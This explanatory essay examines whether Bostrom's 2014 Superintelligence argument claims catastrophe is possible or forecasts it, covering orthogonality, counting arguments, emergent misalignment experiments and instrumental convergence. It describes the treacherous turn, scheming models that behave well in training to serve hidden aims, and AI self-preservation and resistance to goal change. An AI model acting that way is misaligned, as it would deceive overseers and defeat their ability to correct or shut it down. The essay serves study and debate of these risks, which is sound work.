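# Possibility Claims and Forecasts in Bostrom's 2014 Superintelligence Argument

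## The 2014 argument and the kinds of claim it could make

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what could happen if people build machines far more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He argues that creating one could end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the preface, he writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would similarly depend on what a machine superintelligence did.

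The book had readers well outside philosophy. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) credits it with doing more than any other book to turn worry about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended the book, and that Musk had donated $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe.

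Bostrom's argument has been widely read, but how much he claimed is less clear. He can be read as showing that catastrophe is possible, or as predicting that it will probably happen, at least if nobody takes precautions. Evidence that would refute the prediction might not weaken the possibility claim, so anyone who wants to test the argument has to settle which claim he was making.

### The argument in outline

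The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead over all rivals in technology and other resources to allow complete world domination. Its intelligence would not guarantee good will because, according to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal (something it wants for its own sake), however intelligent it was. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a wide range of final goals would give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and human beings both consist of resources and depend on them. Its builders could not simply rely on good behavior in tests, since an unfriendly machine might cooperate while it was weak and act against people once they could no longer stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Humanity could then easily and quickly become extinct.

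The treacherous turn serves as a reply to an objection, while the other ideas are part of the main argument. Bostrom's own summary, in his eighth chapter, uses only decisive strategic advantage, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by Danaher, also sets out a three-premise argument. It introduces the treacherous turn afterward, as Bostrom's reply to people who propose to test the machine in a sealed environment and release it once it looks safe. If a critic infers that a machine is safe because it behaved well, Bostrom needs only to point out that an unsafe machine could have behaved just as well. This reply leaves open whether the machine being tested is probably unsafe.

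The claims in Bostrom's summary vary in strength. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have final goals unlike any human's, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. He gives no probabilities for these claims. Betz (2017) mapped the argument's premises in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, with a similar mixture of strengths. In his map, the creation of a superintelligence this century is "a serious possibility", and a superintelligence has the means to bring every resource on Earth under its control and is "likely" to do so. The step from having the means to being likely to use them depends almost entirely on instrumental convergence.

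Bostrom recognized that showing what a superintelligence could do does not establish what it would do. He draws this distinction at the end of the chapter on its powers, which is why he then turns to its motivation.

### A bridge that can collapse

"It can happen" and "it is likely" each have several meanings. An old road bridge over a river can illustrate them all.

- Logical possibility: the bridge could collapse under the weight of a pigeon. No bridge would, but the description contains no contradiction, and that is all logical possibility requires. Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, uses the term in this sense.
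- Physical possibility: the bridge could collapse under ten thousand tonnes. The laws of nature and the strength of steel allow it, even if nobody has any way of putting such a load there.
- Practical possibility: the bridge could collapse under a convoy of overloaded trucks. Such trucks exist, and the road leads to a quarry.
- Conditional forecast: if the council opens the bridge to quarry trucks, it will probably collapse within five years.
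- Unconditional forecast: the bridge will probably collapse within five years.

Each of the three senses of "can" requires more evidence than the one before it, and Bostrom's preface contains both the weakest and the strongest. He writes that people could in principle build a superintelligence that would protect human values, but that in practice the problem of controlling one "looks quite difficult".

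The two forecasts are easier to confuse. Say an engineer puts the chance of collapse at 90 percent if the trucks come and 1 percent if they do not, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the council will let them come. The unconditional probability is then

P(collapse) = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.099,

or about 10 percent. The engineer can say, without contradiction, that the trucks would very probably bring the bridge down and that the bridge will very probably stand. Someone who quotes only one of these has not reported the engineer's view. The same two forms of forecast turn up in writing about superintelligence. The title chosen by Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. Their remark that superintelligent AI "will predictably be developed at some point" is an unconditional one, and a reader could accept either and reject the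 other.

Getting from "can" to "likely" always takes a linking premise. For the bridge, it might be that the steel has rusted through, or that quarry trucks already cross every morning. Adding more possibilities does not supply that premise, because two things can each be possible and still exclude one another. The bridge can be empty at noon and it can be full at noon, but it can't be both. Adding claims about what is likely is more useful, but the chance that they all hold falls as their number grows. If an outcome needs four steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, so the outcome is not likely even though each step is.

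Quillette criticizes Bostrom's argument on the grounds that catastrophe is easy to imagine but would require a great deal to go wrong. This is a serious objection to a forecast, though a weaker one if several routes lead to the same disaster, since their probabilities add. It doesn't count against a claim that catastrophe is possible. And with extinction at stake, lowering the probability to 41 percent would be little reassurance.

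### How each kind of claim meets the evidence

One instance proves a possibility claim. If a bridge of a certain design has fallen down, bridges of that design can fall down. Observation can almost never refute such a claim, and Popper's treatment of existential statements helps explain why. These statements say that something exists, with no limit of place or time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example. Finding a unicorn would prove the statement, but failing to find one would not refute it, because nobody can search the whole of space and all of time. Popper therefore refused to count such a statement, taken by itself, as part of empirical science. A claim that something *can* exist is even harder to refute, because even a completed search would establish only that no unicorn ever existed, not that one was impossible.

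Possibility claims can still be refuted. A contradiction in the description refutes a claim of logical possibility, and a well-tested law of nature can rule out a claim of physical possibility, as thermodynamics does for perpetual motion machines. A claim of practical possibility fails if the necessary means do not exist and nobody could get them. These refutations all rely on argument or theory, and an uneventful record is not enough for any of them.

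An existential claim also becomes testable once somebody adds enough detail to it. Chemists could not test the bare claim that element 72, hafnium, existed somewhere, and they searched for it without success until Niels Bohr predicted its properties from his theory.

Forecasts are different because they can eventually be checked against events. In Popper's account of testing, a scientist deduces predictions from a theory and compares them with what happens, and a false prediction counts against the theory. A single outcome is much weaker evidence against a probabilistic forecast. If an engineer gives a bridge a 90 percent chance of collapse and it stands, the engineer is not refuted, since one in ten such bridges should stand. Testing the engineer's method takes many bridges. If the engineer gives each of a hundred bridges a 90 percent chance of collapse and only thirty fall, something is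 wrong with the method.

A single forecast can still be scored. A common rule subtracts 1 from the forecast probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. If the bridge stands, a forecaster who gave a 90 percent chance that it would fall scores 0.81, and a colleague who said 10 percent scores 0.01. But one score is weak evidence about anyone's judgment, and a forecast without a date or a number can't be scored. "The bridge will probably fall one day" can never be shown wrong, because it sets no deadline.

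Both difficulties apply to superintelligence. Bostrom reckons that the number of failures that amount to existential catastrophe will be either zero or one, so there can be no track record to learn from. He still favors stating probabilities. In an endnote to his first chapter, he concedes that experts in many fields make unreliable and overconfident forecasts, but argues that refusing to state probabilities would hide the problem and that it is better to spread one's estimates more widely. Similarly, in the Oxford Martin School interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he advised thinking of a range of possible arrival dates, each with some probability, instead of a particular year. It is a little odd, then, that the summary of his main argument contains no probability.

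A conditional forecast can't be tested directly until its condition is met. Suppose an engineer predicts that quarry trucks would destroy a bridge, and the council keeps the trucks off. If the bridge is still there in five years, neither the engineer nor the engineer's critics can claim to have been right. In the meantime, people can test parts of the prediction by loading a scale model, or by cutting out a piece of steel and seeing when it breaks. A forecast of what superintelligence would do without adequate countermeasures is in the same position until somebody builds one. Years of safety with weaker machines neither refute nor support it. Because the forecast can't yet be proved wrong, the people making it should test the parts that can be tested now.

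### Bostrom on his own wording

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists his qualifiers, from "possibly" and "might" through "could well" to "very likely" and "almost certainly", and states that he placed each one "carefully and deliberately". Readers can therefore treat the difference between "may" and "likely" as intended rather than stylistic. A critic answering the book or a supporter quoting it should not treat "could" as "will".

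Such a reading has limits. Much of the summary depends on the phrase "could easily", which lies somewhere between a possibility and a forecast. A person who says that a bridge could easily collapse means more than that collapse is physically possible, but hasn't quite said that it will probably happen. Bostrom also warns that the qualifiers on individual claims are not enough. He writes that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", and adds in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." He also says he has probably missed considerations that would overturn some or all of his conclusions. So even an "almost certainly" in the body of the book expresses less confidence than it would on its own.

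Bostrom published anyway because he thought the alternatives were worse. He singles out the "null hypothesis", the view that people can for the time being safely or reasonably ignore the prospect of superintelligence. Because this is the book's stated target, the argument must show more than that catastrophe is logically possible, but it need not show that catastrophe is more likely than not. A lower probability can be enough, just as a one-in-twenty chance that a bridge will collapse is enough reason to inspect it.

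The probability needed to justify precautions depends on what is at stake and how long the precautions take. Danaher attributes to Bostrom the view that an existential risk deserves serious treatment even when its overall probability is low, because the loss would be so great. Brundage argues that superintelligent machines may be decades away, but that keeping them safe will take enough work to justify starting now. In Brundage's view, newspaper critics who point to the limitations of present-day AI often overlook this.

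Brundage concludes that the book demolishes the null hypothesis. His review also shows how easily a careful reader can shift from one claim to another. In one place he credits Bostrom with showing that an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, is a possibility worth strong consideration, which would be enough to refute the null hypothesis. In another he reports Bostrom as arguing for the much stronger claim that the default outcome of developing superintelligence is "likely to be catastrophic".

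### Answers to claims nobody made

The most public exchange over the book was about whether its argument depends on when superintelligence will arrive. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, asked fellow researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the book does not depend on any such date. The book supports their reply. Bostrom writes in the preface that an imminent breakthrough is "no part of the argument", and says only that superintelligence is "somewhat likely" to arrive this century.

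They credited the book with explaining why superintelligent AI "may" have arbitrarily bad consequences, but their reply did not establish a forecast of catastrophe. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who say something will never happen, but it gives no reason to think any particular invention is probable. The closest thing to a forecast of harm in their article was a survey Bostrom had used, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The survey went to the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and by Bostrom's count 29 answered.

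The philosopher Luciano Floridi separated the forecast from the possibility claim. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he called true AI "utterly implausible" but granted that it was "not logically impossible". A hostile reply from The Next Web (2016) objected that something that has not happened yet could still happen. The reply defended a possibility that Floridi had already conceded, rather than disputing his forecast.

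Defenders of the argument can also overstate it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in an online discussion that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and asked why a superhumanly intelligent robot would want to take over the world. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on the dangers of superintelligence, welcomed this as agreement with the orthogonality thesis. It answered his question by saying that taking over the world is a really good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. Bostrom's summary makes the more guarded claim that an agent with a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources "in many situations". Pinker may well have needed an answer about instrumental convergence, but a reader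 who finds MIRI's version too strong has not yet found anything wrong with Bostrom's.

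## Orthogonality: intelligence and goals

The argument for catastrophe relies on the claim that intelligence does not guarantee wisdom. People often expect a very intelligent being to be wise as well, so they assume a superintelligence would see that a life spent making paperclips is pointless and would turn to something better.

Bostrom named the opposing idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, almost every point would represent an agent that could exist. He then made the more careful claim that almost any pairing is possible "in principle". In the 2014 book, he kept the careful wording but cut the phrase about varying freely from his statement of the thesis.

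The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. A very simple machine may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The 2012 paper called such constraints "weak". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that the book no longer does, and argues that the exceptions, strictly speaking, refute the thesis, because countless goals are too complicated for a given mind or would undermine themselves. That may be right, but the argument for catastrophe requires only a highly intelligent machine with a simple, bad goal.

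### Intelligence without wisdom

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, regardless of whether the ends are worth having. Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) explains that this is close to how economists think about rationality. To an economist, someone who longs to count every blade of grass in the world can be as rational as anyone else.

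Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't have to disagree, since the man could still be a superb planner.

A critic who defines intelligence to include good values changes only the label. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, observes that if a machine can build structures around whole stars, refusing to call it intelligent does not make it less powerful. Müller and Cannon object instead that other parts of the wider argument may need a broader sense of intelligence.

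The more serious objection is about moral knowledge. Suppose that some true beliefs are motivating in themselves, so that anyone who really understands that cruelty is wrong is moved to avoid it. If intelligent agents acquire more true beliefs, a superintelligence would learn the moral facts and act on them. David Hume's theory of motivation blocks this argument, because Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that some desire is always necessary. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could survive without it:

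- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs urged.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

Danaher expects a committed moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover, to reject the appeal to overriding desires and say that moral beliefs are the overriding ones. Danaher thinks the suggestion that intelligence need not bring the relevant beliefs is harder to defeat. He struggles to imagine a machine without anything like beliefs or desires. He concludes that people should proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because nobody knows whether the moral objection is sound and the stakes are high.

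Bostrom's replies are about enough to support the claim that a brilliant agent with a terrible goal is logically possible, but none of them gives a reason to expect one.

### "Logically possible" and "technically easier"

A footnote in the 2012 paper is the clearest evidence for reading the thesis as a possibility claim. Bostrom writes there that the thesis makes almost any combination of goal and intelligence "logically possible", but "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. The main text of both the paper and the book also describes the points on the graph as logically possible agents. Logical possibility is the weakest sense of "can", and Goertzel complains in his 2015 review of the book that what is possible in principle is seldom of much interest in science.

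Later defenders read the thesis in the same way. Arbital presents it as a statement about which designs are possible, and says it has no bearing on whether a human researcher would want to build a paperclip maker or a kind machine. The entry distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, some possible agent pursues paperclips. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and pursuing paperclips for their own sake is no harder than working out how to make them for pay. Even the strong form describes only how such an agent would function if it existed, not how likely anyone is to build it.

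Alongside the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom makes a bolder claim about which goals are easier to build into a superintelligence. In the conclusion of the 2012 paper, he writes that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is as possible as a benevolent one, and "probably technically easier" to build. In the book, he changes this to "technically a lot easier" and infers that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may have some such random or simple goal. He left the possibility claim unchanged but made the claim about ease firmer, although he had already made the comparison without "probably" earlier in the paper.

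The claim about ease is a linking premise that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support, and it isn't enough by itself to justify a forecast. A car without brakes is easier to build than one with them, yet nearly every new car has brakes, because manufacturers know that people want to stop. Nobody has an obvious reason to want a superintelligence that only calculates pi. Ease matters mainly if the builders don't try to give the machine good goals, or try and fail. Bostrom includes that condition in his phrase about special effort, and because he then writes "may", he still hasn't said that a bad goal is likely.

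He also seems to have had in mind a programmer who writes the goal down. A programmer could specify the goal of calculating pi in a line or two, but not the goal of promoting human welfare. The developers of current language models don't write a final goal into them. They train the models on huge amounts of text and feedback, so the goals that are easy to write down may not be the ones that training easily produces. *Orthogonality*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that the thesis doesn't bear on how easy a given goal is to create. It separately claims that the goals training instills most easily are complex, weird and unintended. The orthogonality thesis is compatible both with Bostrom's view, which predicts trouble because simple goals are easy to build, and with Yudkowsky and Soares's view, which predicts it because training most easily produces complicated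 ones.

### Armstrong's narrower defense

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and it is hard to see how an agent with the goal of being much less efficient, for example, could have become clever. Other goals are too unwieldy for an agent to function, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. Armstrong sets these cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal.

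Armstrong's arguments address the three senses of possibility in turn. For logical possibility, he relies on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives. The same mathematics works whether the reward depends on paperclips or on lives saved. But AIXI is incomputable, so no real machine could run it. To reach physical possibility, Armstrong imagines an agent of this kind using its unlimited resources to design a real machine that will pursue its goal. If the design works, it doesn't matter that the designer could never exist. The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that the designer would succeed, which is the point a doubter would question.

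To argue for practical possibility, Armstrong starts with the range of human goals, which includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He thinks that if we can build human-level AI at all, we could give it any goal that some human has had. We could also go beyond human goals by combining programs. For example, we could pair a capable system whose main goal is to survive with a simple overseer that deletes it unless it makes paperclips. Armstrong compares this to a person working with a gun to their head, whose abilities are unchanged but whose efforts serve somebody else's purpose.

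Superintelligence is a harder case, because the process of creating one might restrict its goals. Armstrong finds it very unlikely that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals, because this would have to happen even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to stop it. He also argues that anyone who had an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, could connect it to a less intelligent machine with a bad goal, which would ask the oracle what to do. He is less sure that he can rule out a milder restriction, in which some large categories of goals are impossible. He accepts that his arguments do not "prove" the thesis for machines that people could actually build.

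Armstrong therefore supports a stronger kind of possibility than Bostrom's footnote does, but he makes no forecast. He expects real designers to use particular methods and to aim for a narrow range of possible goals. For them, he writes, the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that high intelligence will not by itself produce good goals.

### Three claims under one name

One of Armstrong's phrases is easy to misread. He says that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on final goals. This could mean that few combinations are impossible, or it could mean that a clever machine is about as likely to have one goal as another. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good effectively, criticizes such wording in both his paper and Bostrom's. It separates three claims that people make in the name of orthogonality:

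- Possibility: almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- Substantial chance: there is a real likelihood that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise.
- Independence: intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so AI is extremely unlikely to share human aims.

The post treats the possibility claim as trivial to defend, the claim of a substantial chance as plausible but in need of its own evidence, and the independence claim as the least defensible. It warns that people may accept the possibility claim and come away believing one of the others.

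To find out whether this happens, the author ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The polls are weak evidence because the samples were tiny and the results conflict. Some people in the first poll may have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither intelligence nor goals logically implies the other, which is roughly what Bostrom claimed. In the second, someone commented early on that a lack of any statistical relationship was "clearly false", which may have influenced later answers. The author estimated that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to mean that intelligence and goals are independent.

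The distinction itself holds up much better than the polls, and a numerical example illustrates it. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both accept the orthogonality thesis. For simplicity, they consider only five final goals the first superintelligence might have, and each assigns a probability to every goal.

| Final goal | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare, as the builders intended | 95% | 5% |
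| Answering questions and otherwise doing nothing | 4% | 5% |
| Calculating digits of pi | 0.4% | 40% |
| Making paperclips | 0.3% | 30% |
| Counting grains of sand | 0.3% | 20% |
| Total for the three harmful goals | 1% | 90% |

Pi, paperclips and sand count as harmful here because a superintelligence devoted to any of them might use up what people need to live. Both people give every goal a probability above zero, so they can agree that a superintelligence could have any of the five, but their estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of 90. Proving the thesis wouldn't help anyone choose between their estimates, because both of them expected it to be true.

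The independence of intelligence and goals doesn't show that disaster is nearly certain either. Suppose the optimist's percentages apply equally to stupid machines and brilliant ones. A machine's intelligence would then be no evidence about its goals, and the chance of a harmful goal would still be 1 percent. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, you have to add that goals are drawn more or less at random from a range in which nearly all of them are bad.

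The orthogonality thesis can change the estimate of someone who believes that intelligence guarantees benevolence. Suppose a person is 80 percent sure that great intelligence always brings benevolence, and thinks that if it doesn't, the chance of a harmful goal is 30 percent. Their overall estimate of a harmful goal is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 percent. If Bostrom persuades them that there is no guarantee, the estimate rises to 30 percent. Removing that reason for comfort is a real contribution, but the 30 percent comes from the person's earlier beliefs, not from the thesis.

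### Counting goals

Pessimists usually justify a figure like 90 percent with a counting argument. In the general form given in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), if there are many more Xs than Ys in the space we are drawing from, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to superintelligence, the argument is that a machine could have any of a vast range of goals and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival, so the machine will probably have goals that are not.

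If there are N possible goals, H of them are harmful, and each is equally likely, then

P(harmful goal) = H / N.

Three of the five goals in the table are harmful, so if all five were equally likely, the probability of a harmful goal would be 60 percent. Adding a million other pointless pursuits, such as counting the grains on each beach separately, would raise it to nearly 100 percent. The assumption that all goals are equally likely is the kind of linking premise the thesis lacks, and both percentages depend on it.

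A large space of possible minds helps support claims about what can exist. Arbital points out that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, so a claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. This supports the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't help predict which mind somebody will build.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the inference that an outcome is likely because many possible goals would lead to it. They criticize a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to serve a hidden aim. Carlsmith reasons that many goals could lead a model to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would make it behave well sincerely. On this reasoning, there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal we should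 expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 example problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function that gets all 992 examples right can give any answer to the rest, and the number of such functions has more than 430 million digits. If training picked one at random, that function would have only a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on any new problem. By counting, then, networks should memorize their examples and fail on nearly all other problems, but in fact they learn to add.

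Bad networks are possible, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, found one that got 98.5 percent of the new cases right. Some of the bad networks lie very close to the good ones, but ordinary training doesn't end up at them, so the fact that they are possible is a poor guide to how likely they are.

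Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how you divide up the outcomes. If you sort a superintelligence's possible goals into "harmful" and "harmless", the chance of a harmful goal is 50 percent, but if you list the goals one by one, it is nearly 100 percent. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal that could be drawn from such a list. In their view, a model learns many habits that depend on context, and people describe the resulting behavior as pursuit of a goal if that description fits. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

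In a reply below the essay, Steven Byrnes, drawing on a point by Evan Hubinger, argued that the parody should count network settings rather than functions, because training selects settings and many different settings can produce the same function. As a simplified example, suppose each setting is a ten-bit description. A function that needs only three of the bits leaves seven free, so 2^7 = 128 descriptions produce it. A function that needs eight leaves two free, so only four descriptions produce it. A description picked at random is therefore 32 times as likely to produce the simpler function. Counting this way implies that networks will learn simple general rules such as addition, which they do. Byrnes argued that it still implies bad goals, because a simple goal chosen without regard to human welfare would almost certainly be terrible, and an AI capable of long-term deception could do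 well in training whatever its goal was.

Another participant asked what counting goals added once everything had been weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, its bias could have infinitely many values, and almost all of them are wrong, but you can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The critics seem to be right on this point. Once the conclusion depends on the weights, the pessimist has to defend the weights, and listing more bad goals doesn't help.

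Others objected that overfitting, the failure to generalize, was a real problem in machine learning until researchers found techniques against it, so its absence today is poor evidence that untested dangers will be absent too. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of his argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility should get "substantive weight" until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is not especially principled. But it claims much less than a forecast of probable disaster, and it may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the danger deserves attention.

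Belrose and Pope successfully refute the simple counting argument, which can't turn the orthogonality thesis into a forecast. Their 0.1 percent figure for scheming is less well supported. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare, and they give only brief reasons for thinking that training works against it, promising a fuller treatment later. The figure also covers only scheming, and a model could acquire a harmful goal without hiding it.

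### What training has produced so far

Experiments on training might show which goals are likely if counting can't. One participant in the same discussion cited work by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. This behavior was unintended but hardly random. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

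In 2025, Betley and colleagues took language models that developers had already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

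The code in the teaching-material comparison was also insecure, so insecure code by itself can't explain the change. The change seems to depend on what kind of assistant would give such code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the basic experiment on four families of models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Each family had three versions, one without the extra training, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code by the same procedure. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, for a total of 2,880 answers, which GPT-4o scored for alignment. Scores fell after training on insecure code in all four families. Relying on one AI model to score the answers is a weakness, but the result is less likely to be an accident of one company's methods because it appeared in models from two developers.

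Other teams have produced the effect with different material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks among its causes, and reports that the effect also occurs in models trained to reason at length. Betley and colleagues later found that even outdated names for birds could unexpectedly shift a model's apparent identity. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that it is easier for a model to take on a broadly bad character than to learn only the narrow bad habit.

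In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the extent of the damage varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterward. They also tried different training schedules on one model, hoping it would learn the narrow lesson without the broad harm, but found no strong case of better general behavior among runs that had learned the training data equally well.

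These experiments add little to the possibility claim, which never depended on them. At most they illustrate it on a small scale, since the same model with the same training procedure can turn out decent or hostile depending on its training examples. They matter for the forecast, because they are evidence about what kinds of character and goals training tends to produce. The same sort of bad character appeared in model after model, and a model's earlier state helped to predict the outcome. Neither would happen if training picked goals at random from all possible ones. But the experiments also count against the assumption that a model learns only what its trainers intended. And they are a poor match for the danger Bostrom described in 2012, because the models became nasty in a recognizably human way rather than single-mindedly devoted to calculating pi.

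How far this applies to superintelligence is uncertain. The researchers deliberately chose narrow and mostly harmful data. Minder and colleagues (2026) argue that such data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless examples. Hostile answers to eight questions also don't establish a model's final goals. The model may be imitating a type of villain common in its training text and have no final goal at all.

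## Instrumental convergence: shared means to different ends

People may be able to predict some of what a superintelligence will do without knowing what it will want. A woman who plans to open a restaurant and a man who plans to sail around the world have different goals, but both could use money and both need to stay alive. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, extends this observation to machines.

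In his 2012 paper, Bostrom claims that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Unlike the orthogonality thesis, this thesis contains the word "likely", so it is a forecast, conditional on somebody building intelligent agents with goals.

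The instrumental convergence thesis is a vague forecast. "A wide range" of goals could mean nearly all of them or one in ten, and "many" agents could still be a minority. Just before the formal statement, Bostrom writes more boldly of "almost any intelligent agent", and in the book he settles on "a broad spectrum" of agents. He doesn't quantify any of these phrases. A highly intelligent machine with no interest in money or survival would not refute the thesis, which allows exceptions without limiting their number.

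The thesis also joins two claims, that certain things would be useful to have and that agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow denies that the second follows from the first. A billion dollars would help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Some people have told him that getting such things would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the drawbacks minor without assuming something about its desires. That seems to go a little too far, because an agent that can get a resource with less time and energy has more of both left for almost anything else it wants.

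Stephen Omohundro published the underlying idea in two 2008 papers, which Bostrom calls pioneering. Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His forecast covers all advanced systems, while Bostrom's covers many agents, but Omohundro's no longer applies once somebody takes countermeasures. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person feels and may resist. He points out that most people fill out their tax returns to stay out of trouble, and that nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

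### Five means and their exceptions

Bostrom names five means that he expects to be useful to many agents, and he qualifies all five.

Bostrom begins with self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own life. This reason is weaker for goals that don't extend far ahead. A program that can copy itself also has little reason to protect any particular copy.

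Bostrom thinks that for a software agent, keeping its final goals is even more basic than survival. An agent that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent that change. He gives four kinds of exception. An agent might adopt a new goal to win others' trust, for instance by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake. It might change because others care what its goals are, or because one of its goals is to become a different sort of agent. It might also drop part of a complicated goal that takes up memory and will almost never matter. People change their goals too. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake but not feel that love yet.

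Greater intelligence helps with most goals, but an agent with good advisers may not need much of its own, and thinking takes time and effort. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. He expects the motive for self-improvement to be strongest in an agent with nearly unlimited ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

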